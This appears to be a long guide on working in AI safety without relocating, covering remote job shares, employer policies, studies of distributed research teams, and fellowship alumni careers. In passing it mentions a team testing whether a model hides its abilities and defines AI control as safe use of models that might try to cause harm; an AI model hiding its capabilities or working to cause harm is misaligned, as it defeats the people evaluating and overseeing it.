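That is about 12% of a 160-hour month. An hour of the adviser's time on the plan, an hour on the graph and two on the draft would cost $400. A researcher with only $100 should spend it on the plan, because mistakes are easiest to fix before the experiment begins.

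## Getting hired without moving

A job gives a researcher a salary, colleagues and a manager who reads their work. But many employers want their staff in one building because they find research easier to coordinate in person, so researchers who can't or won't move have far fewer jobs to apply for.

### How many jobs are open to remote applicants

In 2023 the job board run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed 112 roles in AI safety and policy. San Francisco had 61 of them (54%) and London had 16 (14%). The other 35 (31%) were either remote or in other cities such as Washington, so the remote share must have been well below 31%.

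In November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 52 organisations and tagged 18 of them as hiring remotely worldwide. Those 18 had 53 of the 253 vacancies it counted, or 21%. Nearly half of the 53 were at FAR.AI and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 95 vacancies between them, and none of the three had the worldwide tag.

The 21% is probably too high, because each tag covers a whole organisation. Epoch AI has the tag, for example, but wanted its new talent scout to live in the Bay Area, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. 80,000 Hours also gives no vacancy count for 20 of the organisations and warns that it may list too few roles outside the United States and Britain.

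Individual adverts give a lower figure. *Jobs*, a list of vacancies posted between 18 February and 5 March 2026, includes about 52 AI-related roles. Eight of them (15%) were open to people anywhere and two more to people anywhere in the United States, while 22 were in the Bay Area and eight in London. Only two of the eight worldwide roles were full-time research posts, one at Epoch AI and the other in international strategy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and neither was in technical alignment.

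AI safety still compares well with the wider job market. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify nearly 600 million job adverts, counting a job as remote if the advert offered at least one remote day a week. Fast AI Jobs' *Only 13% of AI Startup Jobs Are Remote. Here's Where They Hide* (2026) uses a stricter definition and treats a part-remote job listed under San Francisco as office-based.

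| Jobs | Date | Share | What counts as remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 80,000 Hours | November 2026 | 21% at most, roughly | Employer hires worldwide |
| AI-related roles in *Jobs* | February–March 2026 | 15% | Open to people anywhere |
| AI start-ups | August 2026 | 13% | Advertised as remote |
| Start-ups building language models | August 2026 | 6% | Advertised as remote |
| All jobs, United States | Mid-2026 | 9–10% | At least one remote day a week |
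| All jobs, Britain | Mid-2026 | Nearly 17% | At least one remote day a week |

The national figures include nurses and cooks, who can't work from home. In American occupations that people could do entirely from home, an average of 16% of adverts offered at least one remote day in 2025. About the same share of jobs at AI safety employers require no office days, so these employers are probably more flexible than most employers of office workers.

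Hansen and colleagues also found that differences between industries explained only 9% of the variation in remote offers among 31,636 American employers. Employers that began offering remote work early were still offering it more often years later. A remote applicant will therefore usually do better looking for employers that already have remote staff than trying to persuade one that doesn't.

### What particular employers allow

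The policies below come from adverts and staff statements on the dates shown. They can change quickly and often differ between roles.

| Employer and role | Date | Where the person could work |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, research scientist | About late 2025 | Berkeley, or most countries with two hours' overlap with Berkeley |
| AE Studio, alignment data scientist | March 2026 | Los Angeles, or remotely in the United States |
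| Center on Long-Term Risk, summer fellowship | 2023 | London preferred, remote considered |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, summer fellowship | 2026 | Listed in London only |
| Anthropic, fellowship for safety researchers | 2025 | Shared offices in Berkeley and London, or remotely in the United States, Britain or Canada |
| OpenAI, most staff | 2025 | Three days a week in the office |

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, preferred fellows to come in person but made an exception for one fully remote fellow in 2022. Applicants who can't relocate should ask about exceptions before applying. OpenAI has advertised a safety data science job in San Francisco or New York, so applicants could choose between the two cities but would still need to be in the United States.

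Employers can also become less flexible as they grow. In 2025, BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Program Manager* allowed work from anywhere in the world, with a strong preference for London. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board listed Britain as BlueDot's only location. Apart Research is more flexible than most. In mid-2026, 80,000 Hours' *Apart Research* listed four openings, all remote worldwide, including an engineering job at $70,000 to $100,000 a year.

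### Remote in one country or remote anywhere

A job advertised as remote may still be closed to most of the world. In June 2026, Effective Altruism's opportunities board listed remote jobs at FAR.AI and the research group Truthful AI that were open only to people in the United States. AI Safety Connect, which organises events, wanted someone living between the time zones of London and Dubai.

An earlier snapshot of 80,000 Hours' job board, apparently from 2024, listed 897 roles across all causes, of which 106 were remote worldwide and 47 were remote within the United States. Someone in the United States could therefore apply for up to 153 remote jobs, while someone in Kenya could apply for 106.

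Required working hours can also rule people out. FAR.AI's two-hour overlap with the Californian working day is easy for someone in Japan, where the last two hours of that day fall between 8 and 10 in the morning in winter. The first two fall between 5 and 7 in the evening in London and between 8 and 10 at night in Nairobi. Someone in Bengaluru would have to work until half past midnight or start at 4:30 in the morning. The job advertised in 80,000 Hours' *Business Operations Associate / Specialist* required four hours' overlap with the British working day, which suits people in Nairobi and Bengaluru much better.

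Employers usually need a registered company in a country before they can put someone there on their payroll. Many small nonprofits avoid this by using an **employer of record**, a company that already has a legal presence there. It signs the employment contract, pays the salary and taxes, and provides the benefits local law requires. The research organisation pays the employer of record a fee and directs the person's work. FAR.AI hires this way outside the United States. The Safe AI Forum uses a platform called Deel, which operates in more than 160 countries, although the exact terms depend on where the person lives.

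Other organisations hire people abroad as contractors. Future of Life Institute's *Public Security Policy Researcher* explains that the institute can put only people authorised to work in the United States on its payroll, and that anyone else would be an independent contractor. Contractors pay their own tax and insurance and usually get no paid leave, so $100,000 as a contractor is worth less than $100,000 as an employee. Applicants can compare two offers better if they first ask about notice, sick pay, leave and the currency of payment.

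Remote staff often earn less too. For a job that closed to applications in September 2026, 80,000 Hours offered $136,000 to $176,000 in San Francisco but $104,000 to $135,000 to people working remotely elsewhere in the United States, about 23% less. Remote staff in other countries would get £72,000 to £94,000, about 14% less than in London. For someone in a cheap city, that salary is still several times the living costs in the earlier grant budget.

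### The argument about untapped talent

By early 2023, a forum post called *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?* had argued that the field was losing able people because they would not move. Its author admitted to wanting a remote alignment job. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nearly all alignment jobs require people to move, mostly to the Bay Area, one of the most expensive places in the world.
2. Moving is a bigger risk for people with little money, a mortgage, children or elderly parents, or no well-known employer on their CV to help them find another job if this one ends.
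3. These people are also harder to notice. Employers look for research experience and for signs of prestige, such as a top university. People who expect no job at the end have little reason to spend their evenings on research.
4. Employers therefore underestimate how many good candidates they are missing, and a few excellent ones could make up for some loss of efficiency from remote work.

The author added that some of these people might later move for a secure senior job, but couldn't get one without first holding a junior job. Opening offices in more cities would help only a little, because the field was too small to support many.

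Steps 1 and 2 are plausible, though step 1 is less true than it was. Step 3 is also weaker now, because part-time programmes such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp let people build a record while keeping their jobs. The last step is the hardest to establish, because the author did not know how large or talented the group was, and inferred that it was large mainly from the number of people who never move.

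The field also has many more applicants than it did, including the many people now finishing research fellowships. Many of those fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. An employer with hundreds of trained applicants who are willing to move may gain little from considering hundreds more who aren't. But even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, according to the same analysis, so the field probably loses good people, including many who would have moved.

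A simple model shows how much a larger applicant pool could help. Suppose an employer tests 100 applicants and hires the one with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve, that person will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 200 applicants, that rises to about 2.75. If test scores and job performance have a correlation of 0.5, the person hired will on average perform about 1.25 standard deviations above the average applicant with a pool of 100, and 1.37 with a pool of 200.

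Doubling the pool therefore improves the expected hire by only 0.12 standard deviations, which a modest loss from working apart could cancel. Raising the correlation to 0.6 with 100 applicants would improve the hire by 0.25, about twice as much. A larger pool would help more if a few researchers were far better than everyone else, or if the people who won't move were unusually good. On this model, employers should improve their tests first, which would also help people without a prestigious CV.

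Another objection is that people who care enough will move. A commenter on the forum post *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* wrote that some people have very good reasons to stay, such as family, but that otherwise it made little sense to pass up such important work because of its location. Willingness to move may reflect commitment, but it also depends on savings, visas and whether anyone at home needs care, none of which affects how well a person designs an experiment.

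### What would show that the pool is large

An employer could find out how many strong candidates a relocation rule excludes by giving every applicant the same short research task and marking the answers without names, CVs or locations. It would then ask the 20 best applicants whether they would move. If five said no, requiring relocation would exclude a quarter of them, but if only one said no, the rule would make little difference. The employer could also test the claim about prestige by checking how many of the 20 would have failed its usual CV screening.

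FAR.AI already gives applicants a programming test and hires both remotely and in Berkeley, so it could do a version of this with its own records. But its applicants know they can work remotely. An employer that has always required people to move would first have to advertise a remote option, because people who won't move have no reason to apply without one.

Recruiters also have useful data. De Santis reports that 80,000 Hours' headhunters have a database of more than 16,000 candidates and ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter. They could publish how many of those searches allowed remote candidates and how often a strong match dropped out because of location. Kairos has been hiring an engineer to build a talent database that several organisations would share, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. Neither database would include the people the argument is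 mostly about, those who gave up before applying for anything.

### A search for remote work in 2022

In early 2022, a software engineer who had followed the field since about 2013 looked for remote work at an alignment organisation. They had organised local meetups for about five years and had built a software product alone while working full-time. They found nothing suitable on the job pages of any alignment organisation they knew or on 80,000 Hours' job board, so they asked for suggestions on LessWrong.

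The engineer offered to travel about 10% of the time, mostly to the Bay Area, and to do a work trial on evenings and weekends. Redwood Research and Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, did not seem to be hiring remotely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center weren't hiring engineers. One person replied that Anthropic would want people in its California office about a quarter of the time.

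A few replies mentioned remote jobs. The Fund for Alignment Research, which became FAR.AI, was looking for contract research engineers at $50 to $100 an hour. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum, was also hiring remote engineers. But by about 1 April the engineer had concluded the plan probably wouldn't work out as hoped and began looking at on-site jobs. They later became more doubtful about remote alignment work in general, because people need to talk more while doing a task that is less clearly defined.

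This engineer could consider moving, so the field had not necessarily lost them. Someone who replied from Australia fits the argument better. They wanted to stay there for family reasons, and every time they changed jobs they made the same search but ended up using machine learning in industry. Both would find more remote employers today, though still none among the three largest AI companies.

### What to offer in place of presence

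A work sample can make hiring a remote applicant less risky for an employer, and it helps most when it resembles the job. For an engineering post, the applicant could reproduce one of the team's published results on a second model and send the code with a two-page note on what changed. This might take 20 to 30 hours, so it makes sense only for the two or three most suitable jobs, and only after the employer has confirmed that it would hire someone in the applicant's country.

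A paid trial shows things a work sample can't, such as whether the person asks for help in time and writes clear updates. FAR.AI's process for research scientists consisted of a 72-minute programming test, a short call, two one-hour interviews and a paid trial of one or two weeks. At its advertised salaries of $120,000 to $190,000, two weeks' pay is about $4,600 to $7,300, far less than the cost of employing the wrong person for a year. Applicants can suggest a trial even if the advert doesn't mention one. People with jobs may have to use their holiday or ask for a part-time trial. FAR.AI says it may be able to assess applicants in another way if they can't do a trial.

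Planned visits can replace some of the time in the office. Four one-week trips a year at $3,000 each would cost $12,000, much less than the $32,000 to $41,000 that 80,000 Hours saves by employing someone remotely in the United States instead of in San Francisco. The first visit should come early, when the new person knows nobody. People who need a visa should check which activities it allows before booking.

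It helps to put all this in the first email, with dates. An applicant might write, "I reproduced your March result on a second model and have attached the code and a short note. I could start a two-week paid trial on 11 January and would be online for the last two hours of your working day. If you hired me, I would spend my first two weeks in Berkeley and come back for a week every three months."

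## Running a research team whose members work apart

When an employer hires someone remotely, the rest of the team has to change how it works, which the applicant may not realize. Many AI safety employers think this is too great a burden.

### The employers' case for one office

A LessWrong developer who had once looked for remote alignment work later changed his mind about it. At his previous job, in a technology company, managers planned projects a quarter ahead, and working apart barely mattered until a few late projects involved too many people. He explained that small alignment organisations, by contrast, are often still deciding what problem to solve. People need a lot of shared background before they can help, and plans can change at short notice.

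LessWrong's team had three people at the time. He guessed that going remote would lower its performance by 30–40% even if it only built website features. The team also spent much of its time working out what would help solve alignment, and he thought being in one place mattered far more for that. He added that remote work needs more coordination, and that alignment organisations have little management time to spare.

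Suppose three people are testing whether a model hides its abilities, and one of them notices that the model has misread the question. If they share a room, they can look at the output together and redesign the test before lunch. When they work apart, one person writes a message, another misunderstands it, and the third replies the next morning. A team exploring a new question may have several such surprises a day, while a team following a settled plan has few.

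Whether remote hiring is good value depends on how much distance reduces an employee's output. In the 80,000 Hours advert described earlier, remote staff in the United States earned about 23% less than staff in San Francisco. Four visits a year, at $12,000 in total, would raise the cost of a remote employee to about 84% of the San Francisco salary. The remote employee is better value if distance reduces their output by less than about 16%, and worse value if it reduces it by 30–40%. This comparison leaves out office rent, which favours remote work, and extra management time, which favours the office.

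### Distance and breakthrough papers

The largest study of distance in research is Lin, Frey and Wu's *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022), which *Nature* published the following year. They analysed 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents, and counted a team as remote if its members worked in more than one city.

They measured how far each paper "disrupted" its field, using the papers that came after it:

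D = (papers citing only this one − papers citing both this one and its references) ÷ (both of those groups + papers citing only its references)

If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 60 cite only the references, D is (30 − 10) ÷ 100, or 0.2. A high score means later researchers treat the paper as a fresh start. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 human genome paper scores slightly below zero.

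The share of papers with a positive score fell from 28% for teams in one city to 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. The gap was much smaller when Lin and colleagues controlled for field, period, team size and other differences, and compared each researcher's remote papers with the same person's local ones. The share then fell from 20.4% for local papers to 19.5% for remote ones, a relative drop of about 4%. The two comparisons differ slightly because the second also counts teams in neighbouring cities as remote.

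Their evidence on who does what is more useful to a team leader. They examined author contribution statements for 21,373 scientists who had published both in single-city teams and in dispersed ones. These scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when their team was in one city, but 51% when it was spread out. Their chance of performing experiments hardly changed (42% and 43%). In remote teams, little-cited authors were also much less likely to develop ideas jointly with highly cited ones.

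Distance may not cause all of this. A team that already has a plan often looks for a distant specialist to carry out part of it, so the specialist's role may be set before distance can affect it. Teams in one city also include more students working with their supervisors, according to the study, and this could explain why junior and senior authors there so often share the thinking.

### Whether the penalty has faded

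Video calls and shared documents have improved greatly since 1960. In *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) tested whether these improvements mattered by following teams with the same members before and after one of them moved to another institution. Across the whole period, moving apart lowered a team's chance of producing work that scored in the top 10% for disruptiveness by 0.6 percentage points, from about 10%.

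The effect was negative until 2010, indistinguishable from zero in the 2010s as a whole, and positive after 2015. In their VoxEU column *Disrupting science*, the researchers suggest that better tools let a team benefit from each member's local colleagues. After 2010, the whole team did better when a member moved to a higher-ranked university.

Lin and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, found a penalty in every period. The two studies define both distance and disruption differently, so they may both be correct even though they disagree. But teams that had started at one institution made more than 70% of the changes that Chen and colleagues studied. Their hopeful result therefore applies best to colleagues who already know each other, and is weak evidence about people who have never met.

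Several critics doubt the disruption score itself. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that reference lists have grown so much longer that scores from different decades are hard to compare. A longer list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which lowers the score. If distributed teams cite more papers than local ones, they would score lower for that reason alone. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) points out that a paper whose references are missing from the database gets the maximum score of 1 once anyone cites it.

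Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, objected to the whole approach in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* (2023). Scientists cite each other for many reasons, including to impress referees, and he thought even the drop from 28% to 22% was too small to act on. He still considers face-to-face meetings vital, for reasons that citations can't measure.

Newer evidence doesn't settle the matter. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues examined 1.6 million preprints in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025). After the pandemic began, the distance between co-authors rose sharply, while papers on subjects other than COVID-19 received fewer citations in their first year. They suspect that remote work lowered quality, but the two trends may have separate causes. Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the *Nature* study, told Physics World in *Remote work expands collaboration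 networks but reduces research impact, study suggests* that their result surprised him because distant teams had historically received more citations.

### Ideas by video and contact between teams

Experiments avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to work apart. In a 2022 paper, Brucks and Levav randomly assigned 602 people to pairs that met either in person or by video to think of creative uses for a product. According to Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*, the video pairs produced significantly fewer ideas but were better at picking their best one. The researchers repeated the test with nearly 1,500 engineers in five countries. In-person pairs again produced more creative ideas, but the ideas that in-person and video pairs chose were equally good.

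People on video looked at each other more and around the room less, and people who looked around more tended to have more ideas. Brucks suggests turning the camera off while thinking, though she bases this only on what her students told her. The experiment studied single conversations, but a research team can think about a problem for weeks, and its members can write down ideas alone before they meet.

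Remote work can also change who talks to whom. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, by Yang, Holtz and colleagues, examines Microsoft, which sent its American staff home in spring 2020. According to Holtz's summary, *The Effects of Remote Work* (2021), the researchers had records of emails, calls and meetings for 61,182 employees. They compared office workers with the 18% of staff who had already worked from home, to separate the effect of remote work from that of the pandemic.

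Remote work reduced the share of collaboration time that employees spent with other groups by about a quarter, and they added fewer new contacts. Much of the effect came from having remote colleagues, so someone who returned to a half-empty office would recover only part of the loss. *Dynamic Silos* (2021) describes a similar separation into closed groups in the email of organisations around the world. Neither study measured whether the work got worse.

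Groups used to working apart may adapt better. In *How Work From Home Affects Collaboration* (2020), employees with little experience of remote colleagues spent 9% less time in meetings and 39% more time sending messages after they began working from home. For those with more experience, meeting time barely changed and messaging rose by only 5%. The more experienced employees may have had jobs that suited remote work anyway, but the result is a reason not to judge a distributed team by its first few months.

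*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a six-month randomised trial with 1,612 employees of a Chinese technology company. Hybrid work, in which employees spent part of the week at home, cut the number who quit by a third. This is good evidence for letting office staff work some days at home, but it doesn't show what would happen to a team whose members meet four times a year.

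### Feedback for junior staff

Working apart most clearly harms people who are still learning. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised June 2026) studied software engineers at a large American online retailer. Colleagues had to review every change to important code before it went live, so the researchers could count the comments each engineer received.

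Some teams sat together, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Engineers who sat with their whole team got 23.9% more comments on their code. When the pandemic closed the offices, everyone got less feedback, but those engineers' feedback fell more. The difference implies that sitting together had increased feedback by 18.3%, or about 1.5 comments per piece of code. Many of the lost comments were ones that the researchers' software classed as helpful or likely to change the code.

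Working a ten-minute walk apart did as much damage as living several states away. When a team had one distant colleague, teammates who still sat side by side also exchanged 14.5% less feedback than pairs whose whole team was in the building, probably because the team moved its meetings online for everyone if one person couldn't be there.

New and younger engineers lost the most feedback. Women lost 39% of their comments, compared with 13% for men, partly because they asked fewer people for help when working remotely. Engineers who were neither young nor new showed no detectable loss.

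When the company later required three office days a week, engineers whose teammates were in the same city wrote better code than those on spread-out teams. Their changes were 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug, compared with a usual rate of 3.5%. Engineers who had sat with their teams before the pandemic also wrote better code after everyone went home, so they had probably learned something that lasted.

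Sitting together reduced senior engineers' output. While the offices were open, those who sat with their teams completed 0.76 fewer pieces of code a month than those on split teams, a large difference given that the average engineer completed about two. A manager who looked only at this month's output would conclude that remote work was a success, and might discover two years later that the junior staff had not improved.

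### Which AI safety work suffers most

None of these studies looked at AI safety teams. The table matches their results to the tasks that seem most similar.

| Kind of work | What happens at a distance | Similar AI safety tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | Fewer ideas by video; people less often help conceive the research | Choosing a research question, developing alignment theory, inventing a new kind of test |
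| Choosing between ideas | No clear loss | Deciding which of ten proposals to pursue |
| Training juniors | Less feedback and more bugs | Supervising new research engineers and fellows |
| Carrying out a known plan | Little or no loss; experienced engineers write more code | Running an existing test on new models, replicating a result, maintaining software |

This evidence partly supports the LessWrong developer. As he described, the losses are greatest where people have the least idea what to do next. But a loss of 30–40% on routine work looks too high. Senior engineers completed more code when they worked apart, and disruptive research fell about 4–6% below its usual rate. Those figures measure different things from his, so they can't replace his estimate. They also come mostly from teams that had some reason to think working apart would suit them. A three-person group that changes direction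 every fortnight could easily lose more.

Most projects also move between rows. A replication, for example, becomes open-ended once it fails for an unexpected reason. The team should then switch from messages to a long call, or bring the next visit forward.

AI agents may change the balance, but this evidence is too old to show whether they do. Emanuel and colleagues' feedback data end in December 2020, and their code quality data end in mid-2024. If agents carry out more of each plan, people will spend more time choosing questions and interpreting results, where nearby colleagues seem to help most. On the other hand, an agent can review a junior's code at any hour, which could replace some of the lost comments. It's less clear that an agent would notice a junior working on the wrong problem.

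### How FAR.AI combines an office with remote staff

FAR.AI, for example, has both remote staff and an office in Berkeley. It was founded in July 2022, and by about late 2025 it had more than 30 staff and had produced over 40 papers. It pays for work travel and equipment. Its researchers briefly investigate many directions, then expand only the promising ones.

This record shows that an organisation with remote staff can produce plenty of research, but not how much the remote staff contributed or whether the same people would have done better in one building.

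FAR.AI's two-hour overlap rule gives remote staff ten shared hours with Berkeley in a 40-hour week. A question that comes up just after the overlap ends waits about 22 hours for a live discussion. This matters little to someone running a long experiment, but a project that needs a joint decision every few hours will move much more slowly than normal.

FAR.AI's way of choosing projects suggests that traveling to spend a week together is most useful during the early investigations, which involve the most guessing. Once the team has decided which investigations to expand, its members can do much of the work from home.

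### Arranging the work of a distributed team

**Overlap hours** are easiest to arrange before hiring. A team in London, Nairobi and Bengaluru that works from nine to five has two and a half hours in common in winter, from 9:00 to 11:30 in London. Adding someone in Berkeley leaves no hours shared by the whole team, because the workday there starts at 17:00 London time. The Californian could work mainly with the London member, who would stay online until 19:00 on two evenings a week. Sharing a time zone solves only part of the problem. In the raw figures from Lin and colleagues, 28% of papers by teams in one city were disruptive, compared with 24% for teams in different cities but one time zone, and 22% for teams that crossed time zones.

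**Written decisions** let people who were asleep during a discussion continue the work. A short note should give the decision, the reason, the options the team rejected and the result that would change its mind. For the earlier project on probes, it might read: "We will test one model, not three, because collecting honest answers takes a week per model. If the probe misses fewer than 5% of lies, we will add a second model." A colleague in another country can then act on a surprising result without waiting for a meeting. Similarly, anyone who joined one of EleutherAI's early volunteer projects could read its whole history. Because these notes take time to write, a team should keep them for choices that would take more than a day to reverse.

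Research teams can work well even if their members meet in person fairly rarely. Collins told Science Media Centre Spain that the roughly 1,250 scientists who worked on detecting gravitational waves lived all over the world but met a few times a year for many years, which he thought was enough for them to develop a shared way of talking about the work. Their discovery led to a Nobel Prize. They also had a common goal and expensive shared instruments, which most AI safety teams lack.

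A new team should probably spend its first week or two together, since most of the teams that did well while working apart in the study by Chen and colleagues had started in person. Later meetings are best held when the team is choosing its next projects. The team can share written progress reports beforehand and use the week to argue about questions, sketch experiments and eat together. In a larger organisation, people from different projects should attend at the same time, because remote work reduced contact between groups at Microsoft.

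Pairing each junior with an experienced colleague in a nearby time zone gives the junior feedback they would otherwise have to ask for. The two should have a half-hour call every working day for the first few months. These calls take two and a half hours of the senior's week, or about 6%, and the manager should reduce the senior's other work to match. Each piece of work should also have a second reviewer, assigned by the manager so that shy people don't have to find one. Reviewers should give their reasons, because a junior who learns only what to change will need the same correction again.

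New staff also need introductions outside their own project. *The Effects of Enterprise Social Media on Communication Networks* (2025) cites research that found significant gaps in the networks of people who started their jobs remotely during the pandemic. In a new hire's first month, the manager could arrange six short calls with people on other projects.

An organisation that can afford only a few desks should give them to its junior researchers and the people who teach them, because experienced researchers with a clear plan lose the least by working from home.

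Teams that mix office and remote workers are harder to arrange than fully remote ones. If four people share an office and a fifth joins by video, the office workers can leave the fifth out by making decisions over lunch. If everyone joins from their own laptop, the fifth is on equal terms, but the other four may talk to each other less. Holtz suggests bringing whole teams in on the same days, or letting only certain teams work remotely. An organisation like FAR.AI could therefore put its remote staff together on some projects and its Berkeley staff on others. The two groups may then lose touch, so one person from each should sit in on the other's planning.

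A team leader can check whether distance is causing delays by keeping a log for three months. It should record each question that stopped someone's work, how long the answer took, and where the idea for each new experiment came from. If these answers usually take a day, the team needs more overlapping working hours or clearer written decisions. If nearly every good idea dates from the week the team spent together, the team should meet in person more often.

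## Careers and influence of researchers who never moved

No public dataset appears to record where AI safety researchers live and how their careers turn out, so nobody can say how much staying away from a hub hurts a researcher's career. The nearest evidence comes from MATS, online AI Safety Camp participants, and a few individual careers.

### What counts as a good outcome

A researcher can stay in the field for years and still earn little, publish nothing or have no effect on anyone else's work. A fair comparison of researchers who moved and those who didn't therefore has to include income, publications and influence as well as time in the field.

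| Outcome | How to measure it | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the field | Works on AI safety at least half-time after one, three and five years | About 80% of MATS alumni work in the field |
| Pay and security | Income left after local living costs; months without pay | 3 of 18 MATS fellows had no job five months after an extension |
| Publications and citations | Papers a year; citations compared with papers of the same age and subject | 68% of 72 MATS alumni had published alignment research |
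| Effect on others' work | Other teams use the method or change their plans | Individual cases only |
| Senior posts | Leads a team, supervises researchers or has founded an organisation | About 10% of MATS alumni co-founded an organisation or team |

None of these figures separates people in hubs from people elsewhere.

The outcomes can also conflict. An engineer at an AI company may earn a high salary and make its models safer but publish nothing, because the company keeps the work private. Counting only papers would favour academics, many of whom live far from Berkeley. Citations are imperfect too, since readers give more attention to authors they already know.

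### What MATS reports about its alumni

In 2025, MATS reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security. It reported about the same share in 2026, by which time it had trained 446 fellows. The programme is mainly in person, but in summer 2026 fellows could take part remotely if their mentor preferred it. Some alumni may have gone home after training in Berkeley, so the 80% figure doesn't show how many people who live in a hub end up working in the field.

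"Working on AI safety" can also cover very different situations. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together they make up 78%, although an independent researcher living on savings is much less secure than someone with a salary. Among all alumni, the share could range from about 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to about 90%, if they had all stayed.

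The MATS extension is the closest thing to a fair comparison. In it, fellows continue their research for four months after the main programme. In spring 2024, 50 people applied and MATS accepted 36, based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they had secured funding. About 16 worked from a shared office in London, four from one in Berkeley and 16 remotely.

All 36 had met the same standard, and those who worked remotely mostly cited visas or personal reasons. The remote and in-person groups were therefore probably more alike than MATS fellows and people on an open online course are. But MATS did not publish separate results for each location.

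Eighteen people answered questions about their careers roughly five months after the extension:

- 61% were working full-time on AI safety
- 22% were doing some safety-related work
- 17% had no job

A third of the respondents were doing independent research, so the 61% is not an employment rate. With only 18 replies, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 83%, even if the people who replied were typical. We would learn almost nothing from dividing them between three locations.

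The fellows' publications don't settle the question either. About three-quarters released a paper, post or codebase. MATS reports that 57% had a peer-reviewed or conference paper, but describes this in one place as a share of all fellows and in another as a share of only those who had released something. If the second description is correct, about 43% of all fellows had such a paper.

The remote fellows had spent ten weeks in the main programme before they began working from elsewhere. They had met a mentor, made friends in the field and started a project. Their results would show how well people work remotely after an intensive start in a hub, rather than how researchers fare if they never go to one. Alumni advised future remote fellows to choose their location carefully and at least consider visiting London or Berkeley.

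Even in the London group, 17% of those who signed up for the office used it little or not at all.

### Why alumni of MATS and remote programmes are hard to compare

A selective programme can have better results than an open one even if its participants learn nothing from it. Selective full-time fellowships reject a larger share of applicants than part-time remote programmes do. When MATS was still accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very capable researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety.

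Suppose two programmes each receive 1,000 applications, including 100 from strong applicants. A strong applicant has an 80% chance of working in AI safety two years later, and any other applicant has a 20% chance. Neither the programme nor its location changes those chances.

| | Selective, in a hub | Less selective, remote |
|---|---|---|
| People admitted | 50 | 200 |
| Strong applicants among them | 45 | 60 |
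| Expected number in the field after two years | 37 | 76 |
| Share in the field | 74% | 38% |

The programme in the hub appears almost twice as successful, but the whole difference comes from who was admitted. The remote programme also has twice as many alumni who end up in the field, which a funder comparing only percentages would miss.

These numbers are invented. Training and location probably both have some effect, but comparing MATS's 80% with a remote programme's results can't show how large either effect is.

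Kidd suggested comparing MATS fellows with junior researchers who get funding and move to a hub hoping to find a mentor. That would help show what MATS adds for people who would move anyway. To measure the effect of the hub itself, MATS could compare fellows who had the same mentor but worked in different places.

People also move between programmes, which makes remote careers look worse. Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI safety fellows go?*. He found that 13 people had gone directly between SPAR and MATS, in either direction, and nine had gone between AI Safety Camp and MATS. If someone starts on SPAR, moves for MATS and then joins Anthropic, a study that sorts people only by where they live now will count them as a success for the hub and leave the remote group without one of its strongest members.

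Clay estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. He called this a directional finding because he used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted. The profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni, and people who had left the field may have been less likely to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. His published analysis doesn't compare alumni by location.

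### Where AI Safety Camp's alumni went

In its evaluation of AI Safety Camp, Arb Research named several alumni whose later careers show that a remote start can lead to a job in a hub.

**Fabien Roger** was, in Arb's view, typical of the new researchers the camp produced. He studied for a master's degree at École Polytechnique in France and, according to Redwood Research, joined its staff in Berkeley in early 2023. He now works at Anthropic on AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they might try to cause harm.

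Arb considered Alex Mallen the most influential of the researchers whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. He studied computer science at the University of Washington in Seattle, a city without a hub, and then worked at EleutherAI, whose community collaborates online. He later joined Redwood, and MATS's *Redwood Research* lists him in the San Francisco Bay Area. His career is the clearest example of someone building a record elsewhere before taking a job in a hub.

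Lucius Bushnaq, who has a PhD in physics, joined Apollo Research in London. In forum comments, he credited the sixth camp with getting him into the field and said that no other formal programme he knew of could have replaced it. Research he began online at the camp continued at Apollo, and so influenced the work of a team in a hub. Four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended one of the camps.

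Apollo Research's advert *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* describes an in-person job in London, with partly remote work considered only in rare cases. This suggests that a career like Bushnaq's would be hard to have from home, but the advert is for a different team, so it doesn't prove that Bushnaq had to move.

**Michael Pokorny**, also known as Rai, went from software engineering at Google to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Arb thought the camp probably played a smaller part in his career.

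**Gavin Leech**, one of Arb's directors, was doing a PhD at the University of Bristol when the evaluation came out in 2024.

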